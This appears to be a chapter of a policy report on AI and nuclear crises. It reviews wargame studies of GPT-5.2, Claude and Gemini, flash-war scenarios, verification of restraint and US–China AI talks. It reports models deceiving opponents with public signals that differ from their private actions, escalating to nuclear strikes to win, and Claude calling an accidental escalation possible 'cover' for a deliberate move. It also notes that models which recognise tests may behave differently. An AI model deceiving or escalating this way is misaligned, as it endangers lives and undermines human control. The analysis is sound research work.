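The best-known experiments test the third role by making language models the leaders of imaginary states. Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran the most widely reported one. He says in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* that nobody is giving a chatbot "the keys to missile silos". But armed forces already use models as advisers, and he expects them to do so more, which is why he studies models as leaders.

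### Payne's crisis games

Jensen and colleagues summarise the first two studies, both from 2024. In one, Rivera and colleagues had models run invented nations and found that most escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. In the other, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis without nuclear options, and found that the models could be more aggressive. Both studies used models that are now several generations old.

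In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had newer models play longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two states in each game resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had more nuclear weapons and a cautious leader, and the other had a larger army and an unpredictable leader.

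In each turn, both models went through three stages without seeing what the other was doing:

1. **Reflection.** The model assessed the situation, the opponent's honesty and its own ability to judge the opponent.
2. **Forecast.** It predicted the opponent's next action and gave its level of confidence.
3. **Decision.** It chose a public signal, which announced what it would do, and a private action, which could be different.

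After each turn, the models saw each other's signals and actions, so they could learn whether to believe the next signal. They chose their actions from a ladder of 30 options. Payne gave each option a value, but the models saw only the descriptions.

| Value | Options |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from complete surrender to a symbolic gesture |
| 0 | Return to pre-crisis positions |
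| 3 to 100 | Eleven non-nuclear steps, from a formal protest to all-out conventional war |
| 125 to 350 | Nuclear signalling, deployment, a test explosion and a threat against enemy forces |
| 450 to 725 | Nuclear strikes, from one military target to several |
| 850 and 950 | A threat to destroy cities, and a final warning |
| 1,000 | Nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres |

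In 95% of the games at least one side reached 450, which Payne calls tactical nuclear use, and in 76% at least one side reached 850, a strategic threat. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing. The mildest action any model took, returning to pre-crisis positions, made up about 7% of choices.

The figure for tactical use may include games in which a model threatened cities without having fired anything, because the threats at 850 and 950 are above 450. The headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) refers to signalling, while Payne's quote on the same page refers to tactical use. The paper gives 95% for tactical use and also for games in which both sides signalled. Axios reported that opponents backed down 25% of the time after an enemy used nuclear weapons, but that figure includes responses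 to signalling alone. For responses to actions at 450 or above, the paper gives 18% in one place and 14% in another.

### Three models and a deadline

Nine of the games had no deadline except a 40-turn limit. The other twelve ended after 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory won. The win counts in the table exclude games between copies of the same model.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
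|---|---|---|---|
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Reached 450 or above | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Reached 850 or above | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| Reached 1,000 | 0% | 14% | 7% |
| Actions that matched signals | 72% | 75% | 50% |

At the lowest levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time. At higher levels, it usually escalated further than it had signaled. It threatened cities in most of its games but never attacked them. Gemini was erratic at every level. It was the only model to deliberately choose all-out nuclear war, which it did by the fourth turn of a game in which each side had been told that the other was about to strike.

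The deadline changed GPT-5.2's behaviour more than any other model's. Without one, it signalled restraint, acted with restraint and lost, but it reached 450 in every game that had a deadline. In one of those games it held back for 18 turns, and Gemini concluded that GPT-5.2's nuclear warnings were a bluff. GPT-5.2 then chose a campaign of several nuclear strikes, which it described as limited to military targets.

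GPT-5.2's win record alone is weak evidence, since a split as lopsided as 0 of 4 against 6 of 8 would come up by chance about 6% of the time. The change in its actions is much clearer. But the deadline may not be the cause, because the games with deadlines also used different and more frightening scenarios. Payne acknowledges he can't fully separate the two effects. He also says GPT-5.2 held back in earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario when nobody enforced the deadline. That would support his explanation, but the paper's list of open-ended games doesn't include that scenario.

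### Did the rules produce the result?

Payne's rules reward escalation. The side that takes the higher action usually gains territory in proportion to the gap, so concessions give territory away. A large enough lead wins the game. Threats against cities gain little territory until one side crosses the nuclear threshold at 450, which gives a model a reason to use a nuclear weapon first so that its threats count. A state can also win by launching an all-out attack, unless its opponent launches one in the same turn. In reality, the victim's second-strike capability would leave the winner with very little.

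The scenarios encourage escalation. In one, the leader is told that allies will defect if the state backs down. In another, the side that strikes first "will likely survive and dominate". A third mentions the nuclear taboo, the long-standing norm against using nuclear weapons, but adds that all options must be considered when the alternative is national annihilation. These instructions make it less surprising that no model made a concession.

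A LessWrong post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, criticises another rule. Whenever a model took a nuclear-level action, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the simulation would replace it with one that was one to three rungs higher. Payne meant these accidents to imitate miscommunication and technical failure, but they could only make things worse, whereas a real failure might also stop an order from getting through. The 46 accidents caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. In those two cases GPT-5.2 had chosen 725 and 950, so its 14% in the table is due to the accident rule. The post also notes that even the most aggressive model chose 450 or above in at most 11% of its actions. That is compatible with Payne's 95%, because a game counts towards that figure if it contains even one such action.

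But the rules don't explain everything. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game ran for all 40 turns and neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. It was the only one of the 21 games to stay below 450. When Claude played itself under the same rules, the game ended in seven turns.

### The same model in other tests

Two later studies included GPT-5.2 and got very different results.

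In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models a single decision. Two invented countries compete for a resource, and only one has nuclear weapons. After nine rounds of escalation, the model advises the nuclear power on its last move. A launch guarantees victory, and the other country can't retaliate. In the prompt, the leadership expects to win, and there is no mention of civilians. Touchent presented the decision as a move in a game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike.

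Jensen and colleagues at CSIS and Scale AI asked eight models about 151 expert-written scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The models could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat or attack, or a nuclear threat or attack, and they had no score or opponent to beat.

| | Payne | Touchent | Jensen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's task | Lead a state for up to 40 turns | Advise on one final move | Recommend one course of action |
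| Does escalation win? | Often | Always | There is nothing to win |
| Can the enemy retaliate with nuclear weapons? | Yes | No | Depends on the scenario |
| What GPT-5.2 did | Reached 450 in 64% of games, but never chose all-out war | Launched in 93% to 100% of runs | Chose a nuclear attack in under 2% of answers |

GPT-5.2 launched nearly every time in Touchent's game, even when its side was certain to win without launching. So the same model can look aggressive or cautious depending on the task, and none of these percentages estimates how often it would recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis. The most important factor seems to be whether the researcher has told the model to win and made escalation the way to do it. This is not entirely reassuring, because a government at war would also tell its AI to win.

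Small changes to a question also affect the answers. In the escalation scenarios of Jensen and colleagues, nuclear threats and attacks made up between 8% and 23% of a model's answers. When a model answered the same question five times, with the options in random order, it gave the same answer all five times in only 43% of cases. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when the state they advised was North Korea. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike made three models choose nuclear options more often.

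The text that models learn from may also affect whether they escalate. Payne suggests that they learned from Cold War writing that treats small nuclear weapons as usable, and that later training, in which people reward helpful and harmless answers, made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate. Nobody outside the AI companies can check this. Touchent found indirect evidence by translating the prompt. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was certain to win without launching, it launched in 40% of runs in English and never in Japanese. Its Japanese reasoning often mentioned moral consequences and millions of lives, although the prompt mentioned neither. Touchent thinks Japanese text about nuclear weapons may reflect the memory of Hiroshima and Nagasaki more strongly.

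The effect is real for that model but fragile. Telling Claude to do all its reasoning in English raised its launch rate from 40% to 93%. When told to reason in Japanese about the English prompt, it launched in 37% of runs, about the same as with no instruction. Five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of the language.

### Human players and stronger models

Payne's results look extreme compared with the human record, because no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. He replies that we may have been lucky, and that the taboo might break under pressure it has not yet faced. A fairer comparison would have people play the same game, with the same rewards for escalation. People trying to win a game might launch nuclear weapons more readily than presidents would.

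Leo Keay, in RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, compares models and people in more realistic settings, including a war over Taiwan in 2030. He supplied a model with military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from earlier wargames, then ran hundreds of simulations. Sides that used nuclear weapons usually did so when they were about to lose the war in one region, long before their survival was in danger. This use was mostly limited, and most wars ended in stalemate or bargaining. Keay's exercises with human players suggested the same threshold. The agreement is encouraging, but because the model had lessons from earlier wargames, it may partly have reproduced what human players did in them.

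It is unclear whether stronger models would be more careful. In Touchent's English prompts, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched unless its side was losing, while the smaller Sonnet 4.6 often launched even when its side was not losing. But when a launch was the only way to win, Opus launched in 90% of runs and Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three, in only 10%. Greater ability seems to have made Opus better at recognising when a launch was unnecessary, without making it unwilling to launch. None of the three studies tested a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra, let alone a superintelligence. Models that can tell when they are being tested might also behave differently in a real war.

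### How a flash war could start

All these tests gave the models time to reason, and no human was in a hurry. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher writing in the Perry World House collection, worries about a "flash war", in which automated systems respond to each other so quickly that they do serious damage before anyone can understand the situation and stop it.

He takes the name from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. A large automated sell order began pushing American share prices down, and fast trading programs reacted to the fall and to each other. Prices dropped sharply within minutes and recovered most of the loss soon afterwards. No trader had wanted the crash, even though each program had done roughly what its owner intended.

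A military version might go like this:

1. During a crisis, two states let AI systems defend their networks, satellites and airspace without asking permission for each response.
2. A satellite belonging to the first state fails. Its AI wrongly concludes that the other side has jammed it, and disables a radar station in reply.
3. The second state's AI treats the loss of the radar as preparation for an air attack. It shoots down nearby drones and moves missile launchers out of their bases.
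4. The first AI detects the launchers moving, takes this as confirmation that an attack is coming, and strikes some of them.
5. The leaders receive their first full briefing when people are already dead, and each government has records that seem to show the other started it.

Whether an exchange of attacks escalates depends on each system's rule for responding, not on its speed. If each response is 20% stronger than the attack before it, the twentieth is about 38 times as strong as the first attack. If each is 20% weaker, the twentieth has about 1% of the first attack's strength. Speed affects whether people have time to correct a bad rule. Payne's games are a warning because his models did not back down after most nuclear actions. The games also give little reason to expect that a system would admit a mistake. When an accident made Claude escalate further than it had chosen to, it wrote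 that the accident might "provide cover" for a deliberate nuclear move.

A war between AI systems would differ from the stock market crash of 2010 in two ways. First, a five-second trading pause in one important market helped end the crash, and exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades, but no authority above states can halt a war and nobody can undo a missile strike. Second, traders had already given their programs full authority to buy and sell, while governments say they will keep nuclear decisions for people. A flash war is therefore most plausible in cyberspace, air defence and fighting between drones, though it could still leave leaders facing a nuclear decision within minutes.

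Keeping a person in charge doesn't remove the danger of escalation if that person has no time to think. Brundage lists people relying too heavily on an AI's recommendations as one possible cause. An officer with ten seconds to approve a strike would in effect let the AI decide. Brundage adds that hotlines between governments may be too slow unless states prepare them for this kind of crisis, and he sees no public evidence that states have done much to prepare.

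### Could AI advice calm a crisis?

Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that AGI could make crises safer. In her view, most crises escalate because each side misreads the other's signals and intentions. A system that could model how a rival would interpret a blockade, or what sanctions would do to its economy, might warn leaders about consequences they had missed. She wants rival states to build separate simulations that use common rules and formats, so that they at least start from similar forecasts. Chatbots tend to give similar answers. People dislike this in art and journalism, but Kreps thinks it would be useful if it led two hostile governments to expect the same result from a war.

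Shared forecasts could remove one of Fearon's causes of war, disagreement about who would win, but each state would still have a reason to leave its secret weapons out of the forecasts. Kreps accepts that a state that becomes transparent alone could put itself at a disadvantage, but she hopes that transparency could grow in small steps that each side can check.

She also considers the objection that leaders might trust a flawed model too much, or that a small error might grow as it passes through several stages of a decision. She answers that armed forces should test these systems early and record their known faults, much as they keep maintenance records for aircraft. This is sensible for faults that appear often. It is harder to prepare for a model that fails only in a severe crisis, because there are so few to test it on.

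Payne's games give some support to both sides. In the first-strike scenario, Claude pointed out that its intelligence reports had significant gaps and that acting on them could cause the war it was trying to prevent. It first pulled its forces back, and Gemini de-escalated in response. That is the kind of advice Kreps has in mind. But Claude then escalated step by step until it won. Across the tournament it was the best at predicting its opponents, and used this skill to exploit GPT-5.2's restraint. Understanding a rival better makes war by mistake less likely, but it also shows an aggressive state how far it can push.

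Predictions that were accurate on average also failed when they mattered most. In one game, Claude had almost won with one turn left and suggested that GPT-5.2's resolve "may be cracking". GPT-5.2 then threatened to destroy Claude's cities and won. A human adviser could easily have made the same mistake, but a government might be slower to doubt an AI system that had been right until then.

These benefits don't require letting an AI act. Kreps describes a tool that forecasts but doesn't control weapons. RUSI's Keay proposes using several specialised models to map how a conflict could develop, while people make every decision. He warns against treating the results as predictions. Both proposals depend on leaders having time to read the advice. A state that used AI both to give its leaders more options and to shorten the time they have to decide could lose much of the benefit.

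The LessWrong critic suggests giving a neutral AI system the narrow power to veto an escalation that people had ordered, but never to start one. The veto would guard against a panicking leader or a false alarm. It would also tempt a rival to test how much it could take before the veto stopped applying, much as Claude did with GPT-5.2. A government would probably accept such a veto only if it believed its rival had one too.

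## Can rivals trust each other's restraint?

Powerful AI would be less frightening if rival states could believe each other's promises about it. A country that is ahead could promise not to use its advantage to crush the others, and rivals could agree to limit how they develop or use AI. These promises need different kinds of proof. Inspectors may be able to check whether a country is respecting limits now, but they can't inspect what it will do once it is much stronger.

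### A leader's promise

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The United States would still build the AI. The aim is to make a preventive attack by those adversaries less likely, so the promise would serve American interests even if Americans cared nothing for China's. As a precedent, the United States at times designed its Cold War nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a nuclear war.

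Rivals struggle to trust each other's restraint because neither can guarantee that it will keep its promises later. Powerful AI makes this commitment problem worse in two ways. First, a penalty that would hurt today, such as a ruined reputation or the loss of $100 billion, might matter little to a country that had outgrown everyone else. Second, a new president might not feel bound by the last one's promise, and even the same president might feel differently once dominance was within reach.

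The concessions states often make to prove their good intentions don't work well here, because an aggressive government would make them too. Suppose China will start a war unless the United States gives up something worth 20, and the United States would lose 50 in the war. A peaceful American government should give it up. So should an aggressive one that plans to dominate China later and values that at 100, because it has even more to lose from a war now. China therefore learns nothing from the concession. It would learn more if the United States arranged to lose 120 if it broke a promise not to dominate China, since dominance would then not be worthwhile even for the aggressive government.

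Patell and Guest doubt that any of the available measures would fully reassure a rival that was certain the United States would gain a decisive strategic advantage and want to use it. Real governments are less certain. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible, a 60% chance that the United States would get it if so, and a 50% chance that it would then destroy their state. The combined risk is 15%. If they would attack at any risk above 10%, American promises only have to lower the last estimate to 30%, which brings the risk to 9%. If they were certain of the first two points, the same promises would leave the risk at 30%. The promises may also need to last only until China catches up.

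### Could China see it, and could America undo it?

Diplomatic statements are the easiest measure to see and to take back. An American president who broke a public promise to an adversary might lose support abroad, but voters at home may not punish him, especially if the United States gained from it. China has promised since 1964 that it will never be the first to use nuclear weapons, but some American officials still doubt it. Regular talks are more useful than a single declaration because they give each side repeated chances to notice changes in the other's intentions.

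The United States could also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their AI should behave. China could read a published specification, but it couldn't easily tell whether the models follow it. Developers still can't make a model refuse a given type of request every time. Anyone with a model's weights can also cheaply train the refusals away, so China would need to know that nobody had altered the Pentagon's copy. The Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over just two restrictions on Claude, so it would probably object far more to an AI that refused to help attack China.

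Limits built into the chips would be harder to undo. Some researchers want to develop hardware that enforces rules about which capabilities an AI may have. If China could examine how companies designed and made these chips, it might trust them more than a document, and the United States might have to replace the hardware to escape the limits. But the technology could take several years to develop, and China would still have to rule out a secret data centre full of ordinary chips. Even an AI that can't design weapons might discover a new material or a better engine that human engineers could use in a weapon. Limits strict enough to prevent this would also block a lot of useful research.

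American laws are public, and some are hard to change. Congress could require the president to consult it before using force, so that a president who ignored it would face more political damage. But presidents have often found ways around such rules. Successive administrations argued that they didn't need approval from Congress for air strikes on Libya in 2011, Syria in 2018 and Iran in 2025. A 2014 bill defined a significant conflict as combat that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week. A surprise attack with AI-designed weapons might fall outside that definition, because it could be over within a week and involve no troops in combat.

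Secrecy is a bigger weakness of these institutional checks. The weapons that would worry China most would probably belong to Special Access Programs, which protect the Pentagon's most sensitive projects. For some of these, the defense secretary can restrict information to a few senior members of Congress and their staff. The president can also limit notice of some covert operations to eight congressional leaders. Patell and Guest suggest narrowing these exceptions. China would then see the new rules but not the weapons, and it might conclude that the United States had changed the rules because it had something new to hide. The president could also appoint officials with a record of caution, but that would help only while they kept their jobs.

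Patell and Guest think several of these measures together might be enough, although none would be alone. That is plausible if the measures fail for different reasons, but a president who commanded both the armed forces and a superintelligence might be able to ignore most of them at once.

### What inspectors can count

A mutual agreement depends less on good intentions, because each side can check for cheating and respond to it. During the Cold War the superpowers preferred limits they could check. Their first agreement on strategic weapons, in 1972, limited missile launchers rather than warheads. Satellites could count silos and submarines, but not the warheads inside a missile. The Biological Weapons Convention of the same year provided for no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme after joining it.

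With AI, the physical equipment is easiest to check.

| What an agreement might limit | How a rival could check | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Sales records and visits to data centres | Smuggled chips, or chips made in secret |
| Electricity use | Satellite pictures of power lines and cooling equipment | Whether a site is running AI or something else |
| Large data centres | Satellites, followed by visits | Work spread over many small sites |
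| Algorithms | Access to researchers and their code | Almost everything, since a good idea fits in one person's head |
| The purpose of a computation | Examining software and data | Whether the results will later help to build a weapon |
| Human control of weapons | Watching commanders and reading the software | Whether the state would change the software in a war |

Limits on chips and electricity would also become less effective over time. Suppose an agreement caps each training run at 100 units of computing power, and better algorithms each year halve the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. After three years a developer could get the same result with 12.5 units, so inspectors would have to look for projects an eighth of the size.

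Rivals have difficulty checking what each other's chips are doing, because the same chips can be used to answer customers' questions, simulate the weather or train a more powerful model. Training used to be easier to recognise because it required thousands of chips to exchange data constantly. Developers now also train models by having them attempt huge numbers of problems, and much of that work looks like ordinary use.

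Patell and Guest point out that inspectors would have to confirm both that the AI systems they know about comply and that there are no others. Even checking the known systems is hard with today's methods, and ruling out others could mean tracking most of the computing power in a country as large as the United States.

### Why proof can be dangerous

Rivals could save money by agreeing to have fewer arms, but they seldom do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that inspections thorough enough to prove compliance may also reveal secrets that would help an enemy. States can make a deal only if some level of inspection is thorough enough for one side and safe enough for the other.

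States can have good reason to fear inspectors. In the 1990s American intelligence used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services, and in December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed some of those services' buildings.

The same trade-off could prevent an agreement on AI. To use invented numbers, suppose China won't sign unless it has an 80% chance of catching a secret American training run. Satellite pictures would give it a 40% chance, counting chips inside data centres 60%, and examining the code and data 90%. If the United States would let inspectors count chips but not examine its code, no agreement is possible, even if both countries would prefer the limits to a race.

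Nuclear inspectors have found ways to ease this trade-off. Under the New START treaty, American and Russian inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid the design. A similar count of AI chips would be less informative, because it wouldn't show what the chips were doing.

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter for Perry World House, say that AI is in an arms control "dead zone" because military and civilian AI are often the same system, so inspecting it would expose both military and commercial secrets. Nuclear technology, by contrast, has a narrow range of uses and visible facilities.

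Better technology might help rivals check each other's restraint. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are working on. The developer would later have to show that each snapshot came from a training run it had declared. Inspectors could check a sample on computers that both sides trusted, without taking copies away. This would make it harder to misuse known chips, but it wouldn't reveal hidden ones. The two governments would also first have to agree on which computers to trust.

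Vaynman and Volpe would instead try to make military AI easier to recognise. They suggest a "cartel" of leading states and companies, rather than a universal treaty, to enforce common standards for military systems, such as watermarks, separate hardware or particular safety protocols. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, since governments might pay more for approved systems and shut others out of their markets. This would be difficult because armed forces like using commercial AI, as the Pentagon did with Claude, and because states have most reason to hide the systems their rivals most want to see.

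### Could AI make a promise binding?

Some researchers hope AI could help solve the problem of trust it creates between rivals. Engineers might be able to build a program that can't depart from a commitment, whereas a president can always change his mind.

Game theory offers some support for this. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player could submit a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both cooperate. Neither can gain by submitting a different one, because the opponent's program would then defect. In theory, two states could give AI systems that work this way control over part of their armed forces.

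Today's AI is badly suited to this, because its behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers that nobody can read like a list of instructions. Each state would also have to know that the program it had read was really in control of the other state's forces, and that the other state had no second army outside the program's control.

The promise would have to survive upgrades too. An AI that helps design its successor would have to refuse to build one that didn't make the same promise, and so would every later generation. Patell and Guest warn that this could be dangerous even if it worked. Developers want to be able to correct an AI's goals when they turn out to be wrong, but they couldn't fix a mistake in a promise that nobody can remove. A government could also use the technique to make its AI permanently loyal to a bad cause.

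Rivals might find it easier to limit particular weapons. Drexler suggested in the 1980s that states could build "active shields", weapons with built-in limits on their offensive use. A missile might fire only after its sensors detected an attack, for example, or be unable to cross a border. Even imperfect limits would help if they made a first strike likely to fail while a defence was still likely to succeed. But engineers would have to define an attack in a way that a machine could detect, and the owner could secretly build more missiles without the limits.

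A state could also hand over something valuable to guarantee a promise. In one version, the United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them. If breaking the promise is worth 80 to the United States and the chips are worth 100, it should keep its word. But if superintelligence raises the value of dominance to 800, the threat of losing the chips is no longer enough to deter it. The United States might also take the chips back by force, though it would have to attack both the host and the rival at once.

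In a harsher version, a system that detected an American first strike would automatically destroy or lock important American assets. An enemy that fooled the system could do great damage without attacking. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such arrangements today, and they aren't sure it should.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The two governments' actual agreements are far more modest. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not agree to inspections, which would have been difficult because a state could automate a launch system by changing its software. But neither leader had much reason to want a machine to make that decision. The statement was useful mainly because each government learned from it that the other felt the same way. This matters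 if each would automate its launch decisions only out of fear that the other had already done so.

Trump and Xi held three summits in 2026 before December. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) says the first, in Beijing in May, promoted a relationship of "strategic stability". In September, Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York for more specific talks on AI. Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the New York talks the countries' first dialogue on AI, although officials from both had discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024.

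In public, the two presidents sounded further apart. Two days before the September summit, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the day of the summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China did too. A few hours later, Xi stood beside him at the White House and said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

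The two sides then published separate accounts of what they had agreed. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, to meet by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". It also said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the Chinese statement was a single page with few details. It promised a communication mechanism for AI-related incidents, a dialogue in November and a memorandum on crisis communications between the two armed forces. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out a gap that matters more than the different names: it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

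### Making the incident channel work

Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two would then need a threshold for notifying each other, and probably technical staff to run the channel. He thought an AI agent that broke into computers in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks, and said that both leaders should hear quickly about anything affecting nuclear command systems.

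Even with a clear threshold, governments would still have reasons to keep quiet. A government that reports an escaped AI also reveals that its controls failed, and perhaps what the AI can do. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how it protects sensitive information. The channel is therefore most likely to work for accidents that have already crossed the border. If an American AI agent has shut down a Chinese hospital, China will know something is wrong, and the United States gains more by explaining that the shutdown was an accident than by saying nothing.

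A communication channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, China's defence ministry declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

On 23 September Amodei proposed a more ambitious plan to the UN Security Council. Countries would start with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build systems to verify each other's commitments, and then set up a global alert system. The United States and China have started with a two-country version of the alert system, which requires the least trust.

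Countries that expect to lose from verified limits would be suspicious of them. Roytburg reports that Pakistan warned the council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 countries and no major Western democracies. American chip controls give such countries a reason to worry. A system that tracks chips to verify an agreement could also help the United States find the chips it doesn't want China to have.

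### The Shenzhen summit and human control

Bessent had higher hopes for the November summit. In a speech on 10 November, reported by The Straits Times, he said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". Six days later, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres.

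Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports a familiar contrast, with Trump warning that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi calling for human control. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but the two sides announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. It isn't clear whether the new AI dialogue held a formal session in Shenzhen, or whether the incident channel is working yet.

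The most specific result came from a television interview on 20 November, when Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. China's state news agency, Xinhua, said only that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control" (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). This is compatible with Bessent's account, but it doesn't mention weapons and presents human control as Xi's proposal rather than a joint decision.

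Bessent also described the agreement in two ways. A Reuters report in The Straits Times quotes him as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", which is a much weaker rule than one about all military decisions. An air-defence system that shoots down a missile without human approval would break the stronger rule but not the weaker one. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

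The weaker rule would change little. Admiral Cooper has said that humans always make the final decision to shoot, so even the American campaign against Iran, with its thousand targets in a day, would probably comply. Bessent said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition". An agreement that demands little of either side is easier to keep, but for the same reason it is weak evidence that either would accept a limit that hurt its interests.

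Joint declarations of restraint can mean little on their own. Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin declared in Shenzhen that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Russia had endorsed the same sentence in January 2022, less than two months before it invaded Ukraine and began using nuclear threats to discourage Western help. Bessent said the leaders also had a "very robust discussion" about containing the growth of nuclear arsenals, but he announced no limits.

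Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, supports the understanding on human control but thinks it needs clear definitions. China's armed forces have tried to use AI to make decisions faster than their opponents, and he told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments specify which decisions humans must make. He also wants analysts to work out concrete scenarios in which an AI error starts or prolongs a war. American and Chinese officials could do some of this work together without inspecting data centres or revealing code. For example, they could compare what each would do if one side's automated air-defence system mistakenly shot down the other's aircraft.
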